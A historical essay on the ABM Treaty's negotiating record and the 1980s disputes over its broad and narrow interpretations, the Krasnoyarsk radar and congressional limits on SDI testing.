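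For several months the Soviet side had not agreed to ban future systems. On 17 September Smith told the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, that the treaty had to define an ABM system as well as its components, because otherwise the parties might find that they had limited only launchers, interceptors and radars. In November Aleksander Shchukin, another Soviet negotiator, accepted a ban on mobile systems but objected to "prohibiting something unknown". On 9 December Oleg Grinevsky of the Soviet Foreign Ministry offered to accept the American Article II if the Americans gave up a separate paragraph on future systems, but Garthoff refused. The next day Shchukin asked why the parties should prohibit new components that did the same job more cheaply, but he responded favourably when Nitze suggested that neither side deploy a new type without the other's agreement.

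On 20 December, Grinevsky proposed joining the definition to the list of components with "namely" or "consisting of", either of which would have made Sofaer's reading of Article II much stronger. Garthoff instead proposed the crucial phrase, "currently consisting of", noting that it would leave the treaty open to components other than the familiar ones. Grinevsky agreed to take the wording to the Soviet delegation. The Senate staff may be right that the Soviets also received an assurance that the parties would deal with future systems elsewhere. That would explain why they accepted the phrase, but the word "currently" would still be in the treaty.

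In January 1972 the Soviets moved toward the American position. On 11 January Grinevsky and a colleague, Nikolai Kishilov, agreed that Articles I, II and III would ban future systems and that the agreement should cover new kinds, such as laser interceptors, though others in their delegation had not yet agreed. On 26 January Grinevsky reported that the Soviets had "accepted the American position on the subject entirely", except that they wanted a jointly agreed interpretation instead of a paragraph in the treaty. On 31 January Garthoff read out the American understanding that neither side could deploy anything beyond what Article III permitted, and Grinevsky saw "complete agreement". The next day the Soviets asked for the words "based on other physical principles".

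The administration's history was thus accurate for 1971 but misleading about the outcome. Perle correctly told Reagan that the Soviets had insisted on an agreed statement instead of a treaty article. He left out that Grinevsky had accepted the American position in substance and then described the remaining difference as one of form. Directive 192 likewise mentions Soviet resistance but not the change in January.

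The archives do not refute one part of Sofaer's argument. Almost all these exchanges concern deployment, and in Burr's summaries no Soviet negotiator states outright that Article V forbids testing a laser in space. On 11 January Grinevsky and Kishilov named Articles I, II and III, not V. Under the narrow interpretation, Article V applies to new technology by inference, because Article II covers that technology and Article V uses the term that Article II defines. That is an ordinary way to read a legal document, but it is not the explicit promise that some critics of the administration thought the record contained.

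The closest thing to direct evidence is a disagreement between two old colleagues, Rhinelander and Nitze, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Rhinelander recalled that a working group under Sidney Graybeal and the Soviet diplomat Viktor Karpov wrote Article V and agreed that it covered both current and new technologies, but he was speaking from memory and had not looked at the documents for 15 years. Nitze replied that Karpov had said only that it covered "future systems", which could mean future systems built with old technology. That reading is possible, though the negotiators would hardly have needed to discuss a ban on future interceptors and radars.

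The archives also clear up a side dispute about lasers. Some supporters of the narrow interpretation argued that the Americans had written Agreed Statement D vaguely to avoid revealing their interest in lasers. According to the Heritage Foundation, Sofaer answered that the record was full of American references to lasers. Burr's documents show that Nixon did forbid detailed discussion of future systems in August 1971, and Nitze remembered that Garthoff received permission to mention lasers only later. The secrecy was therefore temporary, and it cannot explain the wording the parties agreed on in 1972.

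### What the governments said and did afterwards

The Senate approved the treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2 (De Tar 1988, *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*). Both sides can quote officials' explanations to the senators. Secretary of State William Rogers's letter of June 1972 discussed only the deployment of future systems, and Smith testified that systems based on new principles could "only be deployed if the Treaty is amended". The Heritage Foundation infers from this that development was allowed. The inference is weak, because deploying such systems was illegal everywhere while developing them was legal on land, so an official giving a short summary would naturally mention deployment.

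Melvin Laird, the defense secretary in 1972, was more specific. In the February 1987 meeting, Shultz acknowledged that Laird, when asked, had presented the treaty under the narrow interpretation. Weinberger replied that Laird had been talking about traditional technologies. The Senate staff claimed that neither Rogers nor Smith had explicitly confined the development of new systems to fixed sites on land in official testimony, but this claim does not cover Laird. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn took up the constitutional question of whether such testimony binds a later president. The testimony shows only the American understanding of what the two states agreed, although Moscow could have objected to public testimony it thought wrong.

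Weinberger had a better argument about the years that followed. Neither country could have tested much based on other physical principles before about 1983, so the lack of testing is weak evidence of what either believed the treaty allowed. Officials' statements are better evidence, and the American statements up to October 1985 favour the narrow interpretation.

The Soviet evidence is thinner. The Heritage Foundation considers Moscow's statements unclear or absent, and the Senate staff assert that Moscow had always allowed itself to develop and test such systems, then began pressing the restrictive reading on Washington in March 1985. If so, the Soviet reading was as convenient as the American one, since it would have held back SDI. It would also mean that both governments openly held the narrow interpretation from March until McFarlane's broadcast. That makes it harder to argue that the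 parties had never shared the narrow reading, although half a year of parallel statements is not a formal agreement about the treaty's meaning and cannot show what the negotiators intended in 1972.

The administration reached its conclusion before its lawyers had finished examining this evidence. In February 1987, sixteen months after Reagan called the broad interpretation "fully justified", Sofaer's *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View* described the legal work as "substantially advanced, but still incomplete". The unfinished work included the study of the parties' later conduct. At the meeting that month, Edwin Meese, the attorney general, said that all the administration's lawyers seemed to find the broad interpretation acceptable. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, agreed but said that new evidence had appeared. Weinberger dismissed the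 new evidence as "loose conversation" that took place at the Standing Consultative Commission some 13 years after the treaty.

### Which weapons use "other physical principles"

Even if the administration had won the argument over Article V, it would still have been unclear which devices the broad interpretation freed. It freed only components based on other physical principles, and Sofaer warned in the same memorandum that the treaty does not define these, although Article II defines interceptors, launchers and radars.

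This mattered because the Pentagon's most promising weapon was the kinetic kill vehicle, a small rocket that rams its target. At the February 1987 meeting, Weinberger proposed 60 orbiting "garages" of these rockets, with a possible first deployment in 1993 or 1994. General James Abrahamson, the programme's director, had told Reagan in December that lasers would not be ready until the second or third generation of defences. Harbour thought both camps counted the rockets as ordinary interceptors, but the Heritage Foundation argued they were a new kind of weapon because they used infrared guidance instead of 1972-style radar and destroyed their targets by impact instead of a nuclear explosion.

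Sofaer was more cautious, advising that many of the planned tests would be lawful only if the government could establish that the rockets were not "missiles". In a later letter, published by the State Department, Weinberger wrote that he had "no doubt" that the advanced systems were exotic, but he asked for a formal opinion from Sofaer. Sofaer told Shultz in *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs* that the White House had ordered one on 4 December 1987, with a deadline of 15 January. The weapon that the Pentagon hoped to deploy first therefore also required a reinterpretation of the word "missile".

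## How each superpower came to accuse the other, 1983 to 1989

While American officials argued over what the ABM Treaty allowed them to test, the two governments were accusing each other of breaking it. The Soviet government objected to SDI and, from October 1985, to the legal argument behind it. The main American complaint was about a huge radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The dispute over SDI was mostly about law, since the Americans were open about the right they claimed. The Soviet Union gave a false account of the radar's purpose, which made that dispute mostly about facts.

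### Moscow's reply to the broad interpretation

Soviet officials answered McFarlane's broadcast within two weeks. On 19 October 1985 *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, carried an article by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff. The Joint Publications Research Service, an American government translation service, published it in English in its *Worldwide Report* (1985). Akhromeyev called the new reading "deliberate deceit". He read Agreed Statement D together with Article V and argued for essentially the narrow interpretation. He added that the United States had originated the narrow interpretation, which fits the American records of 1971.

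Akhromeyev thought Washington wanted a "legal base" for every stage of SDI, up to deployment. He wrote that the Soviet Union would not rely on American assurances and might respond with new weapons, including some in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Forces Chief Warns on ‘Star Wars’* reported this as a warning that Moscow would put nuclear weapons into space, which goes further than the translated article. Soviet commentators exaggerated too. The next day, Nikolai Shishlin told Moscow radio listeners that McFarlane believed the treaty allowed deployment, although McFarlane had said it ruled deployment out.

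Akhromeyev also wanted stricter limits than the narrow interpretation set. He proposed banning all work on space weapons outside the laboratory, including tests of "separate assemblies", because satellites could verify such a ban. The narrow interpretation, as American officials applied it, still allowed a state to test a device in space if it fell short of being a component.

By March 1987 Soviet negotiators in Geneva were presenting a similar limit as part of the treaty itself. Henry Cooper, an American negotiator, described their position at a Washington meeting, and Nitze's notes of the meeting appear in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviets considered it a concession to allow laboratory research on other physical principles, and they wanted to ban testing all "components and elements" in space, which they said began 100 kilometres up. The exact wording is uncertain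 because this is the opposing side's summary, but it suggests that both governments had moved away from the narrow interpretation, in opposite directions.

The Russian text may have contributed to this. The English version of Article V uses "develop", but *Pravda* quoted a Russian verb, *sozdavat*, that the American translators rendered as "create". The Soviet news agency TASS used the related noun to describe a proposed moratorium on the "creation" of space weapons, which it said included research. A Russian reader could therefore take Article V to restrict work well before field testing, where the Americans drew the line.

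### The argument at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2024), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, gives missile defence as the main reason. At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* traced the split to the dispute over what the ABM Treaty meant.

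Gorbachev proposed that both sides observe the whole treaty for ten years and allow laboratory tests of new defences. He later insisted that he had not asked Reagan to give up SDI. Whether his proposal would in effect have required this depends on how the treaty is read. Under the broad interpretation, the United States could test lasers in orbit while observing the treaty. Under the narrow interpretation, it could test them only at fixed sites on land, and under a strict laboratory rule, it could not test them outdoors.

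The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* collected remarks by Soviet officials in the weeks after the summit, some of which treated the meaning of "laboratory" as open to discussion. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said that Moscow could accept the restrictive American interpretation if Washington would abide by it. Georgy Arbatov, who headed Moscow's institute for US and Canadian studies, said that the two sides could clarify what laboratory testing meant. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, suggested that some tests could take place in orbit, because scientists think of manned space stations as laboratories. The CIA thought these hints might foreshadow a Soviet attempt to explore a compromise on testing, although Moscow also wanted to turn Congress and the allies against the broad interpretation.

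Sagdeev later made a suggestion close to the American premise. The physicist Sidney Drell told Nitze in March 1987 that Sagdeev thought science had moved past the radars, interceptors and launchers on which the treaty was based. He suggested that the two countries agree on modern equivalents. Sensors of all kinds would replace radars, space stations would count as launchers, and directed-energy weapons as interceptors.

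### Delta 180 and Delta 181

The United States meanwhile designed its experiments to fit the narrow interpretation. In 1986, an experiment called Delta 180 deliberately made two American vehicles collide in orbit. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313* contains the official defence of the experiment, which Reagan approved in August 1988 as part of his instructions for a treaty review. If the Soviets complained, American delegates were to answer that neither vehicle was a strategic missile or followed a missile's path, so the collision was not a test "in an ABM mode". Engineers had also limited the vehicles' range, speed and sensors so that they could not work as a missile defence. The vehicles collided much more slowly than an interceptor would hit a real missile.

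Soviet trackers could probably measure the orbits and the speed of the collision, but they had to rely on what the Americans told them about the sensors. The Americans had a similar defence for a laser that destroyed a stage of a Titan missile in September 1985. Delegates were to say that the laser could not have stopped a strategic missile in flight and was therefore not a component. The instructions also covered Queen Match, a sensor that operated in space but that the US government classed as fixed and land-based because its launcher stood on the ground.

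The Pentagon wanted to go further with the next experiment, Delta 181. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Weinberger told Reagan in February 1987 that engineers had designed it as an intercept and then had to redesign it to miss. Defence officials hoped the broad interpretation would let them restore the intercept, in which a rocket in space would attack a target launched from the ground.

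Nitze explained to Shultz in *Broad Interpretation* the following month that it was doubtful the broad interpretation would allow this. The rocket was a kinetic kill vehicle, and Article V barred ordinary interceptors from space, so the Pentagon had to argue that the rocket's guidance made it something else. But the United States already had a programme for an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody argued then that its guidance exempted it from the treaty.

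Establishing that the rocket was not an ABM interceptor would have brought it under Article VI, which prohibits giving other missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them in an ABM mode. The Pentagon replied that the drafters had been thinking of anti-aircraft missiles, but the article is not limited to them. The lawyers would also have had to show that a new kind of sensor made the launcher one based on other physical principles.

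Some officials proposed that one new component should exempt a whole system from the treaty's limits. Nitze tested this by asking whether the Soviet Union could install new guidance in its Galosh interceptors around Moscow and then ignore the limits on all of them. Common sense suggested that it could not. Asking whether a rival could use the same reading is also a useful test of sincerity, because a government that would refuse its rival that reading probably doesn't believe it.

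Drell doubted the research needed such tests. In the March conversation with Nitze, he said that for about a decade neither interpretation would hold back the necessary work. The interceptor's guidance package weighed some 20 pounds and had to come down to about 2, which was laboratory work. He thought tests with heavier versions were meant to impress the Pentagon and Congress. Nitze's contacts in the SDI programme disagreed, but when he asked them which tests they wanted and how the broad interpretation would permit them, they refused to discuss the details. Delta 181 flew on 8 February 1988 as an observation mission. Its sensors watched 12 test objects and a small rocket launched from Hawaii, and it intercepted nothing.

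### What the unused right did to trust

Reagan expected credit for holding back. In the October 1985 directive, the White House contrasted America's "clear and principled restraint" with Soviet behaviour and cited that restraint as proof of American sincerity. Soviet leaders had grounds to see the situation differently. Until that month, testing a laser in orbit would have broken the treaty under the US government's own interpretation. Afterwards, only a US policy prevented such a test, and a president could change that policy without Soviet agreement. An experiment such as Delta 180 could then look like preparation for something bigger, and within months of that experiment Weinberger was urging Reagan to drop the policy.

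The claim also changed the negotiations. American officials had earlier treated the narrow interpretation as an obligation, but by late 1986 Karpov was discussing it as something the two sides might agree on. Weinberger opposed any such deal and told colleagues he did not want to haggle with the Soviets over how many watts a laser could have.

To its credit, the administration announced its reading before acting on it, which gave Congress, the allies and Moscow time to object. A government that meant to cheat would have been unlikely to explain its legal theory on television. But the announcement also made clear that the United States might one day test weapons in space.

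The NATO allies drew a similar conclusion. *Likely Reactions of NATO Allies to Official U.S. Adoption*, a paper from the State Department's intelligence bureau that Abramowitz sent to Shultz early in 1987, predicted that every ally would react badly to a formal switch to the broad interpretation, because they would see it as almost the same as a decision to deploy. They had supported SDI research on the condition that it stayed within the treaty, and Britain and West Germany had been relieved when Reagan kept to the restrictive policy in 1985. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had publicly endorsed the narrow interpretation. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher reportedly preferred not to interpret the treaty, but her foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, urged Washington to keep to the narrow interpretation.

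The allies' worries were only partly legal. Even a modest Soviet defence might neutralize Britain's and France's small nuclear forces, so they did not want a precedent that Moscow could follow. Other allies feared that a well-defended America would care less about a war in Europe. The bureau also thought allies would blame Washington if the Geneva talks collapsed. These predictions rested on what allied governments had already said.

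### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

By then the Americans had been pressing their own charge for more than three years. In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar under construction deep inside the Soviet Union. The American government raised the matter with Moscow in July, and the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) reported the satellite's discovery in August. The radar's main building was about 30 storeys high. It was a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once.

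Under Article VI, each side promised to build any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can warn of a missile attack but is poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. Large radars also take years to build. As Shultz later explained to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, the rule meant that each side would see the other preparing a nationwide defence long before that defence was ready.

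The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it tracked satellites. This mattered because Agreed Statement F, another of the 1972 statements, banned large phased-array radars outside the places the treaty allowed but exempted those used for "tracking objects in outer space", without specifying where they had to be.

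A rule based on purpose is hard to apply because a radar that can see warheads in space can usually see satellites too. American officials therefore argued from the radar's design. They pointed out in Directive 313 that its angle suited it to watching the horizon, where missiles would first appear, and that it would rarely see satellites in higher orbits. It could not track spacecraft launching from or landing at the existing Soviet sites. It closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and filled a large gap in their coverage.

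Later evidence supports the American case. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the Soviet government had approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to expand its early-warning network. The radar was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. Podvig writes that Moscow hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-surveillance radar. That label was partly true, because the radar would also have tracked satellites, but its main purpose was early warning, which Article VI restricted.

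Americans on both sides of the SDI debate accepted the charge that the radar violated the treaty. In a 1984 article, Gerard Smith, McGeorge Bundy, Robert McNamara and George Kennan called it "a violation of the express language of the treaty", according to *Radar Violation*, a letter in the Los Angeles Times. All four were critics of Reagan's policy, and their article came out before the administration published the same accusation. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 to call the radar a clear violation, as Reagan noted in a compliance report (Reagan Library, 1987).

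### Nitze's point about consistency

The broad interpretation made this strong case harder to argue, as Nitze had warned McFarlane in October 1985. Agreed Statement F permits without qualification large radars for tracking objects in space, so read alone it seemed to favour Moscow. The American charge depended on reading Statement F with the rest of the treaty, but the broad interpretation read Agreed Statement D by itself.

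| Clause | Read by itself | Read with the whole treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed Statement D | Lasers in space may be developed and tested, but not deployed (American position from 1985) | Article V bans developing and testing them (Soviet position) |
| Agreed Statement F | A large radar may stand anywhere if it tracks objects in space (Soviet position) | A radar that also warns of missile attack must stand on the border and face outward (American position) |

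Neither government used the same method of interpretation in both disputes. In his article, Akhromeyev carefully read Agreed Statement D together with the treaty's articles, and the same method would have shown that the radar violated the treaty.

The Americans had a partial answer to Nitze. If the radar was not really for tracking satellites, the exception did not cover it, even on a literal reading of Agreed Statement F. That is probably why the 1988 instructions covered angles and orbits at such length. But this answer is weaker for a radar that tracked satellites and also served another purpose, because Agreed Statement F does not require tracking to be the only purpose.

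### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviets replied with a charge about American early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England. The United States had built radars at both sites before the treaty. In the 1980s it replaced the old equipment at Thule with a large phased-array radar and began doing the same at Fylingdales, although neither site was on the edge of American territory.

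Directive 313 set out the American defence that Article VI restricts only radars deployed "in the future" and therefore protected the two existing sites, including any new equipment that replaced the old. The treaty did not forbid modernizing early-warning radars, and the Soviets had claimed the right to modernize their own. Its drafters had been worried about radars in a country's interior that could support a nationwide defence, whereas the two American radars were outside the United States, in Greenland and Yorkshire.

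Karpov gave the Soviet case in 1988, in talks between Shultz and Shevardnadze, which the State Department recorded. He said that the two sites had five radars in 1972, none of them phased-array, and that the new ones far exceeded the power limit in Agreed Statement F. He said the United States could have built them legally in Connecticut or Washington, but not abroad.

The dispute depends on whether replacing one kind of radar with a much more capable kind counts as "deploying" a new one, which the treaty does not settle. The Soviets had a reasonable textual argument, since Agreed Statement F bans a type of radar and lists exceptions that do not mention replacements. The Americans had a stronger argument from the treaty's purpose and, unlike the Soviets at Krasnoyarsk, were truthful about what the radars were for. But they were again relying on the treaty's purpose, which the broad interpretation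 avoided doing.

### Inspections that could not settle the argument

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the Krasnoyarsk site with four congressional staff members and two outside scientists. They spent about four hours there and took around 1,000 photographs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they found poor construction and no protection against a nuclear blast, and they judged the radar unlikely ever to guide a missile defence. They concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time".

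The State Department replied that nothing the visitors had found changed its view. The visitors had good evidence against the claim that the radar would direct interceptors, but the State Department had the better argument. Article VI also restricts where radars that only give warning can be built, so the radar's location was still unlawful.

A year later Shevardnadze asked for a Soviet visit to Thule and offered to drop the complaint if experts found no violation. Shultz answered that a visit would only show that the United States was modernizing an existing site, as Washington had already said. Both sides already knew what stood at Thule but disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it, which an inspection of the radar could not show.

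A smaller case was easier to judge because nobody had to prove what the Soviets intended. They had moved parts of two radars from their test range to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus. Since they had tested radars of those types in an ABM mode, the treaty and the 1978 statement prohibited deploying them there for any purpose. Shevardnadze protested that one of the radars was only a van. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, replied that the radars' purpose was irrelevant because the issue was their location. The two sides still argued over whether unassembled equipment counted as deployed.

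### The Soviet admission

In private, Soviet leaders made little effort to defend the satellite story. In November 1987 six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, sent the party leadership a memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They mentioned Moscow's explanations but did not argue that the radar tracked satellites, and mainly discussed what they could get in exchange for the radar. They suggested pairing a halt at Krasnoyarsk with one at Fylingdales or, as a last resort, dismantling the radar's equipment if both superpowers promised not to leave the treaty for ten years, which would also have helped to contain SDI.

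The Americans refused to trade a lawful radar for the unlawful one at Krasnoyarsk. At the treaty review in Geneva in August 1988, they threatened to declare Krasnoyarsk a material breach. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explained that such a declaration would have given them legal grounds to end the treaty. Reagan had instructed the delegation to avoid discussing the "precise legal meanings" of the articles or any American definition of "rapid reload", another disputed term.

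Gorbachev then offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. Shultz would consider this only if no working phased-array radar remained. By then each side was also defending its reputation. An ambassador in Moscow told the Los Angeles Times that the affair had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George Bush that the Soviet government would take the radar down without conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, as big as the Egyptian pyramids, was "an open violation of ABM". He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters" with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. During those years he had signed a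 memorandum that put the word "violations" in quotation marks.

The Americans were right about the breach, but they seem to have misjudged the motive. The Reagan administration had argued that the radar and other Soviet projects might be preparation for a nationwide defence. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who had worked on arms control, wrote in a 1995 book that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the general staff chose the inland site because it was cheaper (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Krasnoyarsk*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in brutal weather without the infrastructure needed, they said. As former insiders, they have some reason to prefer an innocent motive, but the 1979 plan and the lack of blast protection both fit their account.

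## How the ABM dispute was settled, 1987 to 2002

The Soviet Union settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1989 by admitting that it violated the treaty, but the two governments still disagreed about testing lasers in space. By then Congress had stopped the Reagan administration from acting on the broad interpretation, mainly by refusing to fund the tests. The American government did not give up the interpretation until 1993, when both sides were already worrying about shorter-range missiles.

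### The push to act on the broad interpretation

On 17 December 1986 Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, asked Reagan to restructure SDI around the broad interpretation. Minutes published by the State Department show that Weinberger pressed the request on 3 February 1987 and suggested that Reagan need not announce anything. Reagan liked this idea and asked, "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, warned that Congress, if surprised, could cut the programme's funding.

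George Shultz, the secretary of state, also wanted to move to the broad interpretation, but only after building a case for it. He pointed out that the law funding the programme already limited tests to those the narrow interpretation allowed. He wanted five or six months to deal with the negotiating record, the two governments' conduct since 1972 and what officials had told the Senate. Weinberger thought the delay unnecessary and argued that Congress had no constitutional power to impose an interpretation on the president.

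In May 1985 the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed the treaty, explained how the United States applied it to devices based on other physical principles. A staff paper for the meeting described this explanation as potentially "very damaging" to the broad interpretation because it was evidence of subsequent practice.

The paper also cast doubt on the practical need for a change. Reagan had ordered Weinberger to report every quarter on how much the narrow interpretation was hampering SDI, but no report had arrived. When the staff asked which tests the change would make possible, the Pentagon gave "fairly general answers".

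News of the meeting leaked within days. According to talking points published by the Office of the Historian, the leak made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan simply to restructure the programme. On 10 February his advisers agreed to finish the legal research and consult Congress and the allies, while the Pentagon listed the changes it wanted. The staff had sketched a timetable for restructuring the programme by 2 May, before a House committee took up the defence budget, but Reagan never gave the order.

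### Senator Nunn's review

Shultz had warned the others on 10 February that Senator Sam Nunn was already reading the negotiating record himself. Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) credits Nunn and the Republican William Cohen, helped by Richard Lugar and Claiborne Pell, with getting the secret record from the administration after many months.

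Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had at first resisted giving the Senate the ABM Treaty's negotiating record, citing George Washington's refusal to give Congress the record of the Jay Treaty. But Washington had refused only the House of Representatives, which has no role in approving treaties. The Senate did receive the record, as Sofaer himself had explained in his book on the Constitution and foreign affairs.

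After the February leaks, Nunn warned Reagan in a letter that acting on the broad interpretation would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". In March 1987 he presented three studies, on what the Senate heard in 1972, the parties' later conduct and the negotiating record. He found Sofaer's analysis seriously wrong on all three.

Nunn's case was strongest on the 1972 hearings. A senator asked whether the treaty would prohibit space-based lasers that attack missiles just after launch. Melvin Laird, then the defense secretary, replied in writing that the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems but did not restrict developing lasers for fixed, land-based systems. His reply refutes Weinberger's later claim that Laird had been talking only about traditional technologies.

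John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, drew the same line between fixed and mobile systems when Senator Henry Jackson asked him about lasers. Senator James Buckley cast one of the two votes against the treaty, partly because it would prohibit developing and testing a laser in space. Sofaer had claimed, in studies that omitted Laird's answer, that the hearings supported the broad interpretation. He withdrew the claim, blamed "young lawyers" on his staff and argued instead that the record was inconsistent.

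The American evidence on later conduct was plain. Successive administrations had applied the ban to new technologies in their annual arms control statements to Congress for fiscal years 1979 to 1985. Some of the Soviet evidence was older than SDI. In 1976, during talks on another treaty, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov remarked that the word "currently" suited the ABM Treaty "because of the unlimited duration". His remark makes sense if the word extended the definition to future technology. In April 1983, a month after Reagan announced the plan for missile defence, General Nikolai Chervov publicly said that Article V banned laser and beam weapons in space. Republican Senate staff had therefore been almost two years too late in dating Moscow's restrictive reading to March 1985.

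The negotiating record was harder to interpret. One American note, from 15 September 1971, records Karpov agreeing that the Soviet draft of Article V covered "any type of present or future components". This is better evidence than John Rhinelander's memory of the same talks, which Paul Nitze had disputed. Sofaer answered that Karpov might have meant improved interceptors and radars. That reading is hard to reconcile with "any type", although the note does not mention lasers. Nunn and Sofaer each thought the secret record supported his own side, and a senator writing in the New York Review of Books complained that their use of it had "resolved nothing".

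### Whether the Senate's understanding binds a president

Even if Nunn was right about the hearings, he still had to show that testimony from 1972 limited what Reagan could do in 1987. The administration argued that it usually did not. In a 1988 letter, White House counsel Arthur Culvahouse wrote that an official's explanation of a treaty bound the president only if the official had communicated it authoritatively and clearly intended it, and if the Senate had generally understood and relied on it.

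This had a serious argument behind it, the earlier one about reciprocity. The Soviet Union took no part in the Senate's hearings, so a witness there might bind the United States to a limit that the Soviets had never accepted. Republican staff of the Foreign Relations Committee added that, under the Senate's own rules, only the whole Senate could qualify a treaty, by amending either the text or its resolution of consent. In 1972 it had done neither, and the documents it approved included Agreed Statement D.

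Nunn replied that if explanations did not count, senators would have to write every important one into their resolution, and "Treaties so laden would sink under their own weight." Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of the Constitution and foreign relations, argued that the president can make only the treaty the Senate consented to, meaning the treaty as the Senate understood it.

Nunn and Henkin had the better argument about American law, since the Senate's consent would mean little if the executive could describe a treaty one way to win votes and another way afterwards. But American law alone could not resolve the worry about unequal obligations, because that depended on what Moscow had agreed to, and the evidence for that was weaker.

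### The Nunn–Levin limits

Nunn and Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would bar SDI tests beyond the narrow interpretation. Republicans delayed the bill with a long filibuster. In late 1987 Congress passed a compromise that funded only tests like those the Pentagon had already described to Congress, all of which the Pentagon had planned to fit the narrow interpretation. The compromise did not declare either interpretation correct. Congress passed similar limits in the following years with much less argument.

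Congress's funding limits determined what the United States would do but left the treaty's meaning unresolved. A president who rejected Nunn's legal reasoning still could not spend money that Congress had withheld. The administration also gave up fairly little by accepting the limits. The rocket that the Pentagon most wanted to test in space was probably an ordinary interceptor, and Article V banned such tests under either interpretation. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who studied the planned tests for the administration, concluded that the programme could address every open technical question identified by then within the narrow interpretation.

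The spending limits did not remove the uncertainties within the narrow interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987) pointed out that the administration justified many tests by denying that the devices were "components". On a stricter reading of that word, many of the same tests broke the treaty. The Pentagon could therefore obey Congress and still conduct tests that Moscow considered violations.

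### The condition on the INF Treaty

The administration also needed Nunn's help with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, in which the two countries agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Three months before the signing, the Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* reported that Nunn had warned he would not support ratification unless the administration backed down on the ABM Treaty.

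Approval required two-thirds of the Senate. Senators also had a practical reason for concern, because an administration that claimed the right to revise its explanations of one treaty was now explaining another. In May 1988, after a long debate in which Senator Joseph Biden led the attack on Sofaer's doctrine, the Senate attached a condition to its consent:

- The United States would interpret the INF Treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate approved it.
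- Evidence of that understanding would come first from the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, and then from the executive branch's explanations to the Senate.
- The president could not adopt a different interpretation without the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or a new statute.

Senator Arlen Specter proposed the administration's stricter test instead and lost 67 to 30. Reagan ratified the treaty but told the Senate he did not accept that such a condition could reduce the president's constitutional powers.

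The condition applied only to the INF Treaty. Its supporters said it stated a constitutional rule that already covered all treaties, including the ABM Treaty. The administration denied this, and no court settled the question. The condition still made another reinterpretation politically risky, because a president who tried one could lose the Senate's support for the next treaty.

### From the Washington summit to the 1993 reversal

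Reagan and Gorbachev met in Washington in December 1987 and agreed on a formula that let each keep his position. Their negotiators were to draft a commitment to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" for a period still to be agreed, while carrying out the tests it permitted. Spring (1991), in *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, describes this as Soviet consent to some tests in space, and reports that the two sides then spent 18 months arguing over what they had agreed.

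President George Bush kept Reagan's position after a review in 1989, even though his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had called a unilateral reinterpretation "unbefitting the United States". That September the Soviet government stopped insisting that the two sides agree on a reading of the ABM Treaty before it would sign a treaty on long-range weapons, but warned that it might leave the new treaty if the United States broke the narrow interpretation. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991 without agreeing on what the ABM Treaty meant.

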